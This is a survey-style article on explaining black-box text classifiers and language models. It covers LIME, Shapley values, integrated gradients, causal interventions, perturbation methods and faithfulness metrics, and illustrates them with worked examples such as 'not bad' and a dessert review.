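# Tree-structured and causal explanation methods for black-box text models

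## Explaining a prediction without opening the model

A text model is a program that takes a piece of text and returns an output, such as a label ("positive review"), a translation or a page of prose. Explanation methods for black-box text models try to establish which parts of the input produced a given output. The model is a black box because the analyst can see its output for any input, but not its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its intermediate states. Many commercial models run on their owners' servers, so outsiders can only submit inputs and read outputs. Even published weights are of limited help, because nobody can read billions of numbers as reasons.

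These methods submit a text to the model, record the output, then change the text and submit it again, so they need very little access to the model. In *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) applied the same procedure to three English-to-German translators: a commercial Microsoft system, a neural network and a human native speaker of German. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, call such methods model-agnostic, as opposed to model-aware methods, which use the model's internal structure.

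A local explanation accounts for a model's output on one input, while a global explanation describes its behavior on all or most inputs. A word that matters across a whole dataset may have no effect in a particular sentence, and vice versa. Still, a local explanation can expose a global fault. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it classified 94% of unseen messages correctly. The local explanation of one message gave much of the weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no bearing on religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned to rely on text in the message headers.

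### The value function

Nearly every method below starts with a value function, which gives the model's output score when only some of the input is kept. The input is split into *n* numbered tokens, usually words or parts of words, and a mask records which ones stay. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses $S$ for the set of tokens that stay and $f(S)$ for the model's output score when a neutral placeholder replaces each of the others. Its example is "The sequel truly elevated the original". If $S = \{1, 2, 5, 6\}$, the model receives "The sequel", two placeholders, and "the original". Each input has its own $f$.

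The score has to be a single number, and the analyst chooses which. For a classifier, Butler and colleagues use the logit of the class that the model picked for the full text. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Generated text is harder to score because the output is a string of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original answer fixed and measures how likely the model is to produce it from the masked input, using the negative log-perplexity, which is the answer's average log-probability per token. This requires an interface that returns token probabilities. If a classifier returns only a label, the score can be 1 for the class in question and 0 otherwise, though this gives less detail.

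A six-word sentence has $2^6 = 64$ masks, so the model could be run on all of them, but a hundred-word paragraph has about $10^{30}$. No method can therefore evaluate $f$ on every mask of a text of ordinary length, and methods differ largely in which masks they try. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 published methods by three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to observe, and how to summarize the results as a measure of influence. It traces their shared idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case with another that lacks a single circumstance.

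The two-word text "not bad" is small enough to do by hand. Suppose that a sentiment model gives it these scores, invented for the purpose, with positive numbers for praise and negative ones for criticism:

| Tokens kept | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "not" | −0.2 |
| "bad" | −2 |
| "not" and "bad" | 1 |

"Bad" alone is strongly negative, "not" alone is almost neutral, and together they make mild praise.

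### One number per word

A saliency score is a number that measures how much a token contributed to the prediction. The quickest way to compute these scores requires the model's weights. A neural network turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient measures how fast the output changes with small changes to each number. *Gradient times input* multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products for each token. In a linear model, this is the coefficient times the feature value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows that this method fails on $F(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets a score of zero, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

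*Integrated gradients*, their remedy, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for "nothing there" and collects gradients all the way from one to the other:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For text, the baseline can be an embedding of all zeros. On the function above, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Its average is ½, and multiplying that by the distance, 2, gives the right answer, 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral, but someone who can only query the model cannot do these calculations.

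*Leave-one-out* needs only queries to the model. It deletes one token, runs the model again and takes the drop in score, $f(\text{all}) - f(\text{all but } i)$. In "not bad", deleting "not" takes the score from 1 to −2, so "not" scores 3. Deleting "bad" takes it from 1 to −0.2, so "bad" scores 1.2. The two scores sum to 4.2, although the text's total score is 1, because each deletion also removes the words' joint effect. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label and found words with negative scores, whose removal improved the prediction, such as "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". This makes the method useful for finding a model's mistakes when the correct label is known. The method needs one query per word plus one for the full text. *AISA*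 (2026), a safety system for highway construction, still applies it to written narratives, using the probability of the predicted class so that no correct label is necessary.

*LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, fits a surrogate, that is, a simpler model trained to reproduce the black box's outputs. It draws random masks, queries the model on each, and looks for a linear function $g$ (a constant plus one weight per word) that makes this sum small:

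$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

Here $z$ runs over the masked texts, and $\pi(z)$ shrinks with distance from the original, so lightly edited texts count more. A cap $K$ on the number of words with non-zero weight keeps the result readable. The weights of $g$ are the saliency scores. If all four versions of "not bad" count equally, the best fit gives 1.4 to "not" and −0.4 to "bad", with a constant of −0.8, and it misses each of the four true scores by 0.8. If the full text instead counts 1, the one-word texts 0.5 each and the empty text 0.1, the fit gives 2.36 to "not" and +0.56 to "bad". Whether "bad" counts for or against the praise therefore depends on the weighting. Lundberg and Lee (2017) point out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that LIME's weighting is a rule of thumb.

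*Shapley values* come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Imagine the words joining the text one at a time, and credit each word with the change in score at the moment it joins. The credit depends on who joined earlier, so average it over every order of joining. With $N$ for the set of all *n* tokens, this comes to

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

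The words in "not bad" can be added in two orders. Adding "not" first changes the score by −0.2, and adding it second raises the score from −2 to 1, a change of 3, so its average is 1.4. Adding "bad" changes the score by −2 when it comes first and by 1.2 when it comes second, so its average is −0.4. The two averages sum to 1, which is the score of the whole text minus the score of the empty text.

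Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that give each feature one additive score, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores and a base value must add up to the prediction; a feature that is missing from the input must get zero; and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score must not fall. They also found a choice of $\pi$ that makes LIME's regression return the Shapley values exactly, and their SHAP software made the method popular. The theorem doesn't settle which method to use, since integrated gradients also has a uniqueness theorem, based on different conditions. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller number all along the path and so sets the output, while Shapley values give each variable half. Sundararajan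 and colleagues favour integrated gradients but concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective".

### What two words do together

The interaction of two tokens is the part of their joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects. For "not bad" it is

$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{not}) - f(\text{bad}) + f(\text{neither}) = 1 + 0.2 + 2 + 0 = 3.2$$

This interaction of 3.2 is larger than any score in the table. It reflects the most informative fact about how the model handles the phrase, which is that "not" reverses "bad", but the two Shapley values do not contain it. The formula splits the interaction equally between the two words. "Not" gets its solo effect plus half of 3.2, which is −0.2 + 1.6 = 1.4, and "bad" gets −2 + 1.6 = −0.4. A model with no interaction that scored "not" alone at 1.4, "bad" alone at −0.4 and the pair at 1 would have the same Shapley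 values, so these values alone cannot distinguish the two models.

In a longer text, the interaction between two words may depend on the words around them. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, therefore compute the four-term difference with various neighbouring stretches of text present or absent and average the results. Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word a single score rate both "never" and "fails" as positive, which would suggest that the model treats "fails" as a compliment. But the prediction turns negative when "never" is masked, so the positive prediction comes from the double negative.

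### Two meanings of "tree"

An explanation can keep interactions by taking the form of a tree, but the literature uses the word "tree" for two different objects. One is a decision-tree surrogate, which imitates the model through a sequence of yes/no tests. In the toy example, the tree first tests whether "bad" is present and then, on both branches, whether "not" is present. It predicts 0 with neither word, −0.2 with only "not", −2 with only "bad" and 1 with both. This tree reproduces the table without error, whereas LIME's linear function missed every entry. The interaction shows up as a difference between the branches, since "not" changes the prediction by −0.2 when "bad" is absent and by 3 when it is present. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed for decision trees in place of the linear function, with depth as the measure of complexity. Butler and colleagues fit many small trees whose predictions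 add up. A tree can also give a global explanation by imitating the model over a whole dataset.

The leaves of a phrase hierarchy are the words of one sentence, and its inner nodes are groups of those words. Each node has a score, but unlike a decision tree, the hierarchy contains no tests. For the toy text, the leaves "not" and "bad" score −0.2 and −2, and their parent, "not bad", scores 1. A reader can follow the hierarchy up from the words to see where the sentiment changes sign. Chen and colleagues show one for a negative review, "a waste of good performance", in which "good" is grouped into "waste of good", the phrase with the strongest score in the sentence. A hierarchy applies only to the sentence it was built from, whereas the decision tree above could give a prediction for any text that can be checked for "not" and "bad".

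### Observing and intervening

Causal methods rest on the difference between observing a variable's value and setting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency without knowing it. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana on the way to work and likely to get a migraine, but bananas have no effect on migraines. She has the deficiency on 20% of days. On those days, she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and a 90% chance of getting a migraine. On other days, both chances are 10%. An observer would therefore see migraines on about 65% of the days she eats a banana and 12% of the days she doesn't.

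Now hand her a banana every morning, whatever she would have picked. She gets a migraine on 26% of days, and she would get one on 26% of days if the bananas stopped. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of this theory, writes the two quantities differently:

$$P(\text{migraine} \mid \text{banana}) \approx 0.65 \qquad P(\text{migraine} \mid do(\text{banana})) = 0.26$$

The $do$ marks an intervention, which sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it and leaving the other causal mechanisms unchanged. The banana is evidence of a deficiency in the first quantity but not in the second, because there the experimenter supplied it.

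A collection of reviews can mislead in the same way. Reviews containing "Oscar" may get high scores from a model that ignores the word, because their writers also use "superb". Counting how often "Oscar" appears in high-scoring reviews would suggest that it matters, but inserting or deleting it would show that it has no effect on the score. This intervention is easy with a black-box model, since the analyst writes the input. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, stress that this reasoning requires little knowledge, because a program's inputs cause its output whatever the causal relations in the outside world. The words of a review determine the model's score even though they don't determine the quality of the film.

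Janzing and colleagues use this distinction to criticize how SHAP "removes" a feature. SHAP averages the model's output over values the feature might have had, and Lundberg and Lee define that average as conditional on the remaining features, as if those had been observed. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the model uses only its first input, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and the two inputs are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely. At the input (1, 1), the conditional average gives each feature a Shapley value of ¼, so half the credit goes to an input the model never uses. If the average instead ignores the link between the features, as an intervention would, $x_1$ gets ½ and $x_2$ gets 0. SHAP's usual computational shortcut also ignores this link, and Janzing and colleagues warn against trying to "improve" it by using the conditional average.

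Covert and colleagues argue instead that only the conditional average is consistent with the axioms of probability. Each side has a point, because the two versions measure different things. The conditional version measures what information a feature carries in a given population, where $x_2$ is as informative as $x_1$. The interventional version is the right one for finding what the model responds to, but it requires running the model on combinations such as (1, 0) that never occur in the data.

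Causal methods for text also differ in what they intervene on. Some estimate the effects of words. Deleting "not" from "not bad" is an intervention, and its effect is the 3 found by leave-one-out. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola extend this to translation, estimating how strongly each input word influences the appearance of each output word. Other methods estimate the effects of concepts, meaning human-understandable properties of a text such as the quality of the food in a restaurant review. No single token holds that property, so a review with "delicious" deleted may still mention that the family scraped their plates clean. Changing the concept requires a counterfactual text, the review the same customer would have written if the food had been poor and everything else about the evening had been the same. Analysts can only guess at that text, so this intervention is less exact than deleting a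 word.

### Why text is awkward

Many of these ideas suit a table of measurements better than a sentence. A blood pressure of 140 can become 139, but there is no word one hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad". Gradients describe small moves in embedding space, where a point near the embedding of "good" usually doesn't correspond to any word. Li and colleagues therefore erased whole words to find the smallest change that would flip a decision.

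Texts also vary in length, so a method built for a fixed list of features has to build a new list for each one. The list can be long, as with the film reviews of 256 to 512 words that Butler and colleagues used. Using larger units shortens it. For questions about encyclopedia articles, they masked whole sentences, which left 64 to 128 units per input, but the explanations then could not distinguish between words within a sentence.

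Word order is the third difficulty. LIME's standard version for text records only which words are present, so it treats "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as the same. The value function distinguishes them by numbering the positions, but masking can only remove tokens, so it can't show how the model would respond to the same words in another order. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained a separate neural network to generate variations that changed both the words and their order while staying close in meaning. Deletion also often leaves text that no one would write. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that the score for an altered image may drop merely because nothing like it was in the training data. The same may be true of a sentence with missing words, so the way a method removes words can change the explanation.

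## Altering a sentence to query the model

A perturbation is an altered copy of the input that an explanation method sends to the model. Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, studied a classifier that labelled the restaurant review "the desserts were very bland" negative with 99% confidence. The table shows how six kinds of perturbation could change that sentence. The autoencoder example comes from their experiments, and the other examples are invented.

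| Kind of perturbation | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Delete a word | the desserts were very |
| Insert a placeholder | the desserts were very (placeholder) |
| Draw a word from other reviews | the desserts were very parking |
| Fill the gap with a language model | the desserts were very sweet |
| Sample near the sentence with an autoencoder | the rooms were very good |
| Ask a large language model for an edit | the desserts were very memorable |

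### Deleting and replacing words

Deletion uses a mask to remove words from a sentence. It requires no computation beyond the model query, and LIME uses it by default. But the result is often ungrammatical, the remaining words change position, and a short text has few variants (only 31 for five words). No variant contains a new word, so deletion cannot show that replacing "bland" with "good" would reverse the model's prediction.

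Deleting words can lower a model's performance even when those words have little meaning of their own. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) tested several language models on two benchmarks after removing punctuation, function words such as "the", or both. Scores fell, particularly on long inputs, even when the only tokens removed were those GPT-4o had classified as safe to remove.

Replacing a removed word with a placeholder keeps the sentence's length and word positions. The placeholder can be the padding token that normally fills unused space in an input, a token for unknown words, or a special mask token. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) uses underscores to indicate to a language model that text is hidden at that point in the prompt. However, the placeholder may never have appeared in this role in the model's training data, and it may itself affect the output.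 Blocking attention to the removed tokens is an alternative, but it requires access to a transformer's internals, which a black-box analyst doesn't have.

Drawing a substitute from the data requires a collection of texts in addition to the sentence. The altered sentence then contains only words from the model's training data, but a random draw ignores the context and produces phrases like "very parking". Each substitute also affects the model's output, so the analyst has to average over many draws, which takes many more queries.

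### Filling the gap with a language model

BERT is a language model that learned to guess hidden words from the words on both sides. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, used it to find plausible substitutes. They put each candidate word $w$ into the gap, query the classifier, and average the results, weighting each by the probability BERT gives to $w$:

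$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{w} p(y \mid w, x_{-i})\; p(w \mid x_{-i})$$

Here $y$ is the predicted class and $x_{-i}$ is the text without token $i$. The token's score is the base-2 log odds of the original prediction minus the base-2 log odds of this average.

Suppose the classifier gives the dessert review a 0.95 probability of being negative, and BERT predicts three words to replace "bland": "good" (probability 0.5), "sweet" (0.3) and "dry" (0.2). If the classifier gives the three new sentences probabilities of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.9 of being negative, the weighted average is 0.265, and "bland" scores 5.7. The score compares a word with its likely alternatives, so it can reveal effects that a placeholder hides. In a review containing "bit disappointing", Kim and colleagues found that "bit" was evidence against the negative label, because a likely alternative such as "very" would have made the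 complaint stronger. Across 500 explanations, words that human annotators had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average, compared with 0.175 when padding filled the gap.

BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so the full average would take that many queries for every word. Kim and colleagues skipped candidates with a probability below 1 in 100,000. *Double Trouble* (2021) kept only the ten most likely and got nearly the same result as the longer calculation on a deletion test (0.473 against 0.478), though the two sets of individual word scores had an average correlation of only 0.72.

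A more serious problem is that the score depends on BERT as well as on the classifier. If BERT had given "dry" a probability of 0.6 and the other two words 0.2 each, "bland" would have scored 3.7, with no change in the classifier. When the context makes the original word almost certain, the average is close to the original prediction, so the word scores close to zero however heavily the classifier relies on it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to prompts. It keeps the token's position but lets the token take any value in the vocabulary, and calculates the effect on the response from the language model's own probabilities.

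### Sampling near the sentence with an autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses a text into a list of numbers, its latent vector, and the decoder turns such a list back into text. If similar texts have similar vectors, slightly changing the dessert review's vector should produce a similar review when decoded. Words can't be changed gradually in this way. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's translation method, SOCRAT, also uses an autoencoder to generate its variations.

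XSPELLS, a method for explaining classifiers of short texts, encodes the sentence, draws 600 random latent vectors and keeps the 200 nearest to the sentence's own. It decodes these into texts, queries the black box for each text's label, and trains a decision tree to predict the labels from the latent vectors. It then selects exemplars, which have the same label as the original and reach the same leaf of the tree, and counter-exemplars, which have a different label and reach other leaves. It shows the user both sets and the most common words in each.

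For the dessert review, Cai and colleagues got the helpful exemplar "the hashbrowns were bland" and counter-exemplar "the mashed potato was good", but also the unhelpful "the only real german food" and "great hotel at this". Random points in a space of a hundred or more dimensions seldom fall close to the decision boundary, the border between texts that the model labels differently. The tree also tests latent numbers that readers can't interpret, so XSPELLS can't show how much each word contributed.

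Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi (2021), in *XPROAX*, replaced the random draws with a search for the boundary. Their autoencoder learned from 200,000 reviews to restore texts from corrupted copies, a form of training that places similar texts close together. For the dessert review, the search goes like this:

1. From a corpus of 20,000 reviews, take the 25 nearest in latent space that the classifier labels positive. These are the first landmarks.
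2. Draw two landmarks at random, with vectors $z_p$ and $z_q$, and move from one to the other in $s = 10$ equal steps, $z_i = z_p + \frac{i}{s}(z_q - z_p)$. Decode each point and query the classifier.
3. From each point with a positive label, move in the same way towards the dessert review itself. The label should change to negative somewhere along the line, so the points fall on both sides of the boundary.
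4. Save the nearest positive text as a new landmark. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 25 new landmarks.
5. Start again from the new landmarks, and stop when no nearer positive text turns up or the search reaches its limit. The neighbourhood consists of equal numbers of the nearest positive and negative texts.

XPROAX then fits a weighted linear model to the neighbourhood, much as LIME does. Because the neighbours contain new words, it also scores words that are absent from the input. For the dessert review, these included the expected "good" but also "sausage" and "rooms". One neighbour, "the sausage were very good", got a negative label. "Sausage" occurred in fewer than 20 of the classifier's 20,000 training reviews, and more than four times as often in negative ones as in positive ones. The classifier had apparently learned to treat the word as negative, a fault that deleting words from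 the dessert review would not have exposed.

The 2023 paper also introduced XPROB, which uses real texts and needs no autoencoder. It starts from positive reviews that resemble the input and adds the input's words to them one at a time, putting each where it best fits its neighbours, based on word-pair counts in the corpus. The results are rougher ("the great desserts, were great food, very bland"), but the user can follow every edit.

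To compare the methods, Cai and colleagues edited each review as its explanation suggested and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. With the neural network that labelled the dessert review, the average drop was 0.83 for XPROAX, 0.82 for XPROB, 0.51 for LIME and 0.29 for XSPELLS. XPROAX and XPROB had an advantage over LIME because their edits could add words as well as remove them. Each explanation took 0.02 seconds with LIME, 0.8 with XPROB, 4.3 with XPROAX and 14.4 with XSPELLS.

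The autoencoder is itself a black box, and a poor one ruins the explanation. When Cai and colleagues gave XPROAX a standard variational autoencoder, the type XSPELLS was designed for, the average drop on Amazon reviews shrank from 0.57 to 0.33. The neighbours of "stay the hell away from this book" then included "where s roy with the rest?", so an explanation based on them has little to do with the review.

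### Asking a large language model for an edit

A large language model can rewrite a sentence fluently when given an instruction, but the rewrite may change more than the word under study. If the language model turns the dessert review into "Sadly, the puddings tasted of nothing", the vocabulary, tone and word order all change at once. If the classifier's output also changes, we cannot tell which difference was responsible. Editing a whole concept, such as food quality, may need that freedom, but scoring a single word requires tighter control.

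Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, therefore choose a mask first and have Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill only the masked positions. Of the 20 rewrites per sentence, ten are meant to preserve the classifier's label and ten to reverse it. A linear model then scores the words. Mihaila and colleagues tested how well these scores separated the words that human annotators considered decisive from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what a random ranking would get. On 50 film-review sentences, LIME-LLM reached 0.681, while LLiMe, a method that paraphrases freely, reached only 0.439. On 50 ungrammatical sentences, where the task was to find the error, the figures were 0.598 and 0.391.

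The gap supports tighter control, but agreement with annotators shows that an explanation looks right to people, not that the classifier uses those words. The procedure also partly determines its own result. For the label-reversing rewrites, it preferentially masks words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and instructs Claude to avoid synonyms for them, so those words will tend to be missing whenever the verdict changes. Even a one-word edit measures the contrast between two words rather than the effect of removing one, since changing "bland" to "memorable" removes a complaint and adds a compliment.

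### Texts unlike the training data

Fluent substitutes are meant to avoid the distortion that broken text can cause. Kim and colleagues give the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rated positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890, while replacing it with "a" gave 0.977. The comma seems to matter only because the padding token disturbs the classifier.

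A text is out-of-distribution for a model if it is unlike the data the model learned from. The usual complaint about such inputs is that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this complaint too weak. They argue that there is no ambiguity for a given trained model, because the analyst replaced some words and that changed the prediction.

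Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary and then explains its predictions by masking each word. Every explanation depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which never occurred in the dictionary. The model's random initial weights and training settings largely determine that output. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned" because they convey something other than what people expect.

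To find out which replacements lower accuracy most, they trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, on two datasets: film reviews, and pairs of sentences that may contradict each other. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, applying five removal methods to the same tokens. Blocking attention and inserting the mask token lowered accuracy least. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa on film reviews, and setting embeddings to zero was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT. Averaging over a language model's substitutes, which Kim and colleagues proposed as a remedy, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

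These results do not quite contradict each other. Kim and colleagues mostly replaced one token at a time, and warned that BERT's guesses get worse when many tokens are missing. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how unnatural a sentence is. If BERT fills the gap in the dessert review with "good", the classifier will correctly label the new sentence positive, but the test will count this as an error. The experiment does show that a realistic replacement is not necessarily neutral.

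Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on masked texts too, adding a copy of each example with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed and the label unchanged. This improved accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between replacement methods, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.7 points on average. The method requires retraining, so it can't be used to explain a model that belongs to someone else.

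Recent work still disagrees about whether masking is safe. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token on the grounds that this creates no out-of-distribution artifacts. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, instead measure the distortion, which they call missingness bias. They compare how often the model predicts each class $c$ on intact inputs, $p_c$, and on inputs with randomly masked parts, $q_c$:

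$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a classifier labels half of all intact reviews negative but 80% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.19. If the shares stay the same, the bias is zero, even if individual predictions changed in ways that cancel out. Sridhar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, on multiple-choice medical questions in which a dummy string replaced some of the words. After they fine-tuned it on masked questions, the bias was still 0.17 on one dataset and 0.15 on the other.

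Their remedy, MCal, corrects the model's output without changing the model. It takes the logits $z$ for a masked input and computes $Wz + b$, choosing the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected prediction matches the one for the intact input as often as possible. For instance, if masking makes a classifier predict "negative" too often, $b$ can shift the scores back. Since the amount of masking affects the bias, they recommend a separate correction for each masking rate. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did, but Sridhar and colleagues report better LIME and SHAP explanations for brain scans, not text. It also needs the logits, which many commercial services don't provide. An analyst without them can still repeat an explanation with a different kind of replacement and distrust any score that changes a lot.

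## Measuring whether an explanation is faithful

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues applied four methods to BERT's prediction for one film review. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. A developer who suspected that the model was basing its predictions on names could not have confirmed or ruled this out from these scores.

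An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model responds to, and plausible if it looks right to a reader. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) measures both, using seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the correct label. One task was to infer from reports of clinical trials whether a treatment had worked. Scores based on attention, the weights a neural network uses to combine information from different words, agreed with the marks far better than random scores did (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect). Yet deleting the words with the highest attention scores did not lower the model's confidence. The model was poor at this task, so there may have been little to explain. But the two measures also disagreed on film reviews, which the model classified well. Attention agreed with the annotators better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280), while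 deleting LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence more (by 0.187 against 0.129).

Some newer tests use language models instead of human annotators. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 mark the tokens needed to answer a question, then checked whether explanations of other models gave those tokens high scores. This still tests plausibility more than faithfulness, because the explained model may have relied on other tokens.

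*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a chosen family of interventions, such as deleting words. An explanation's scores must predict the effects of those interventions within some tolerance, and the model's training must have covered inputs altered in the same way. An analyst of someone else's model can test the first condition but cannot control the second. The measures below differ mainly in which interventions they use.

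### Predicting the output on masked texts

If the explanation is a surrogate, the obvious test is to compare its predictions with the model's outputs on masks that played no part in fitting it. Butler and colleagues use the statistic $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \bigl(\hat f(S) - f(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S \bigl(f(S) - \bar f\bigr)^2}$$

Here $\hat f(S)$ is the surrogate's prediction and $\bar f$ is the model's average score over all masks. A perfect surrogate gets 1, one that always predicts the average gets 0, and anything worse than that gets a negative value. The sums run over every mask, so for long texts Butler and colleagues estimated them from 1,000 test masks per text.

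The four scores for "not bad" were 0, −0.2, −2 and 1. Their average is −0.3, and their squared differences from it add up to 4.68. LIME's linear function with equal weights missed every score by 0.8, so its squared errors add up to 2.56 and its $R^2$ is 0.45. The decision tree that reproduced the table has an $R^2$ of 1. When LIME gave more weight to lightly edited texts, it missed the full text's score by only 0.21 but the empty text's by 2.13, and its $R^2$ was −0.06. Someone who wants to know why the model scored "not bad" positively might still prefer this weighted fit because it is more accurate on the full text.

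Shapley values do badly here for a different reason. Used as a linear function that starts from the empty text's score of 0, they get an $R^2$ of −0.09, while the equal-weight fit got 0.45. Both give the two words the same scores, 1.4 and −0.4, and differ only in the constant. Butler and colleagues cite negative $R^2$ values as evidence that SHAP is less faithful than a fitted linear model. Such values show that SHAP predicts masked outputs poorly, but not that it ranks the words wrongly.

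$R^2$ also depends on which masks the analyst draws. If all masks are equally likely, each word has an even chance of staying, so a 300-word review keeps about 150 words. Fewer than one mask in a hundred million keeps more than 200. A high $R^2$ therefore means the surrogate predicts the model's output on texts missing about half their words, which are very different from the review the user asked about. The surrogate could predict those outputs well and still be wrong about the effect of deleting one word from the full review.

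Butler and colleagues added a test that starts from the full text. They used the surrogate to choose the $r$ words whose removal should change the output most, removed them, and divided the size of the actual change by the original output. A logit that falls from 4 to 1 gives 0.75, as does one that rises from 4 to 7, so an explanation scores well for finding influential words whether they raise or lower the output.

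### Deleting the highest-scored words

Most deletion tests do take account of direction. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average fall in the probability of the predicted class when the top $k$ per cent of words is deleted. In the version that Chen and colleagues use,

$$\text{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[p(\hat y \mid x_i) - p(\hat y \mid \tilde x_i^{(k)})\Bigr]$$

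where $N$ is the number of texts, $\hat y$ is the class predicted for the full text $x_i$, and $\tilde x_i^{(k)}$ is the text after the deletion. "The desserts were very bland" has five words, so $k = 20$ removes one. Suppose an explanation ranks "bland" first, and deleting it lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.99 to 0.39, a fall of 0.60. If the fall on a second review is 0.20, the AOPC is 0.40. DeYoung and colleagues use the same name for an average over several deletions, of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

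The log-odds score replaces the top $r$ per cent of words with padding and averages the change in the logarithm of the probability:

$$\text{Log-odds}(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Bigl[\ln p(\hat y \mid \tilde x_i^{(r)}) - \ln p(\hat y \mid x_i)\Bigr]$$

A lower log-odds score is better. If replacing "bland" with padding lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.33, the score is −1.10. Despite its name, the score compares probabilities, not odds. Pushing a probability close to zero affects it much more than it affects AOPC. A fall from 0.9 to 0.1 and a fall from 0.9 to 0.01 count as 0.80 and 0.89 under AOPC, but as −2.2 and −4.5 here, so a few texts can dominate the average. The choice of measure can also change how methods rank. When Chen and colleagues compared seven methods for explaining BERT on short film reviews, leave-one-out came second on AOPC and sixth on log-odds. The two measures also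 use different ways of removing words, so the difference in scale may not be the only reason the rankings differ.

Deletion tests favour methods that also work by deletion. Chen and colleagues noticed that leave-one-out beat their own, more elaborate method when they deleted few words, and suspected that the way leave-one-out picks keywords matched the test. Leave-one-out ranks words by the same fall in output that AOPC measures. When only one word is deleted, no other method can do better if both use the same output and remove words in the same way. This would be true even if the model reacted only to the oddness of the gap left by the missing word.

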